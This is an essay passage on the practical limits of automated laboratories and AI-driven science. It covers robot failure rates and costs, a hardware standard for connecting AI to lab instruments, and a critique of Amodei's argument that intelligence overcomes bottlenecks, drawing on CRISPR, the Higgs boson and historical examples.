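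The robots stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and they can't always restart themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert in the middle of the night and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras. Stops become more likely as the number of steps grows. If a night's work takes 200 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robots have a 13 percent chance of finishing without a stop. With a 99.9 percent success rate per step, the chance is 82 percent.

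These stops, such as a jammed rack, only waste time, whereas a chemist can learn something about the material from a recipe that doesn't produce its target.

Automation also costs a lot to set up. Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2021 that it would build a remotely operated laboratory for about $40 million. If such a laboratory lasts ten years, that is $4 million a year, excluding staff and chemicals, or $40 an experiment if it runs 100,000 a year and $4,000 if it runs 1,000. Automated laboratories therefore suit long series of similar experiments, such as mixing powders or testing drugs on cells. They are a poor choice for a procedure that changes every week, and they can't speed up a clinical trial that is waiting for patients.

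### Connecting AI to instruments

Many laboratory instruments were not designed to work with other machines, and each manufacturer has its own software, so a specialist can take weeks or months to connect a few of them. A-Lab's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers access to a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which it had begun developing with the Janelia Research Campus. The standard defines a common driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver accepts the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Users also describe the device in ordinary language, including facts that an AI could not find in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns this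 description into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an AI may adjust and which safety limits apply. The standard also works with other companies' AI models (Fortune, 2026).

An AI does not have to think about every movement. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the effect through a camera until it understood the pattern. It then wrote an ordinary program that aligns the laser with a single command.

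Anthropic says that connecting instruments now takes hours or minutes. How much this helps depends on how often a laboratory changes its equipment. If a laboratory spends eight weeks connecting instruments and then uses them for a year, eliminating those eight weeks saves about 13 percent of the total time. If it has to reconnect them after every eight weeks of experiments, it saves half.

The first users report several gains. At Carnegie Mellon, an AI agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras spread across three computers with incompatible software. This made measuring how cells or molecules respond to different doses about three times as fast. At Janelia, one researcher combined the controls of a microscope system that had needed seven separate programs. The quantum computing company QuEra used an agent to develop a controller that keeps its lasers at a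 precise frequency. When a laser drifts, the controller corrects it without human help 99.3 percent of the time.

These are early results that Anthropic and its partners chose to publish, and most don't include a count of failures. The page also describes limits. When samples foamed during a protein measurement at the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs until the researchers corrected it. The standard does not yet work with instruments that lack a programming interface, including some older equipment. Because it only makes existing instruments easier to use, a laboratory that already runs its microscope day and night gains little.

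### Whether intelligence finds a way round its limits

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a general argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that such obstacles give way over time. He lists five things that limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold such an AI back a great deal at first, but he regards only the laws of physics as absolute. Later, the AI may develop a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, help to build a larger particle accelerator, or find ways to make trials simpler.

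Amodei's main example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress. He thinks a large increase in talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than luck. Many began as small, neglected projects, and most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He also argues that many could have come years earlier. In the 1980s, scientists noticed the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR gene editing, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it.

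The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. In 1987, researchers noticed odd repeated sequences whose function they didn't know. In 2005, three groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which they could do because others had by then sequenced enough viruses. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria. A cleverer biologist might have found the match sooner, but only after those viral sequences were available.

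The argument from skill has a similar weakness. People who make several great discoveries often have better equipment and more money than their rivals, as well as more talent. Hughes's inventors are evidence against the argument, because many of them solved the same problem at the same time, as one would expect if they had all needed a component or material that had just become available.

The need to build facilities is the strongest evidence against Amodei's view. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012. They had the theory but needed a collider powerful enough to produce the particle, which CERN's member states approved in 1994 and which started up in 2008. AI might shorten the design work, but somebody would still have to dig a 27-kilometre tunnel and fill it with superconducting magnets. Amodei himself doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better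 with today's limited data, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

Material constraints have been easier to overcome. Within a few years, BASF found iron-based catalysts to replace osmium, and aluminium, once more expensive than silver, became cheap after chemists found a way to extract it with electricity. Both successes took many experiments, so they are evidence of what intelligence can do with a laboratory, but only weak evidence of what reasoning could do alone.

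Permissions depend on other people's consent. Hughes describes how small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years because large networks threatened local government, even though engineers already knew how to build them. In 1985 he named the waste from nuclear power stations as a current reverse salient, a lagging part that holds back the whole system. Four decades later the United States still had no permanent place to put it. The RECOVERY trial shows that officials can remove obstacles quickly when they are motivated, but in that case it took a pandemic to motivate them. Amodei accepts that an AI with good values would respect legal limits, which would leave it only persuasion and better proposals as ways to get permission.

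Amodei's essay concerns the first five to ten years after very powerful AI arrives. In the table of past bottlenecks, Watt's cylinder and the new machine tools took ten years or less, while the electronic exchange and the car battery took about three decades each. Much of those three decades was spent purifying materials, testing designs and learning to manufacture them. To clear the slower kind of bottleneck within ten years, AI would have to make this work about three times faster, as well as speeding up the search for ideas.
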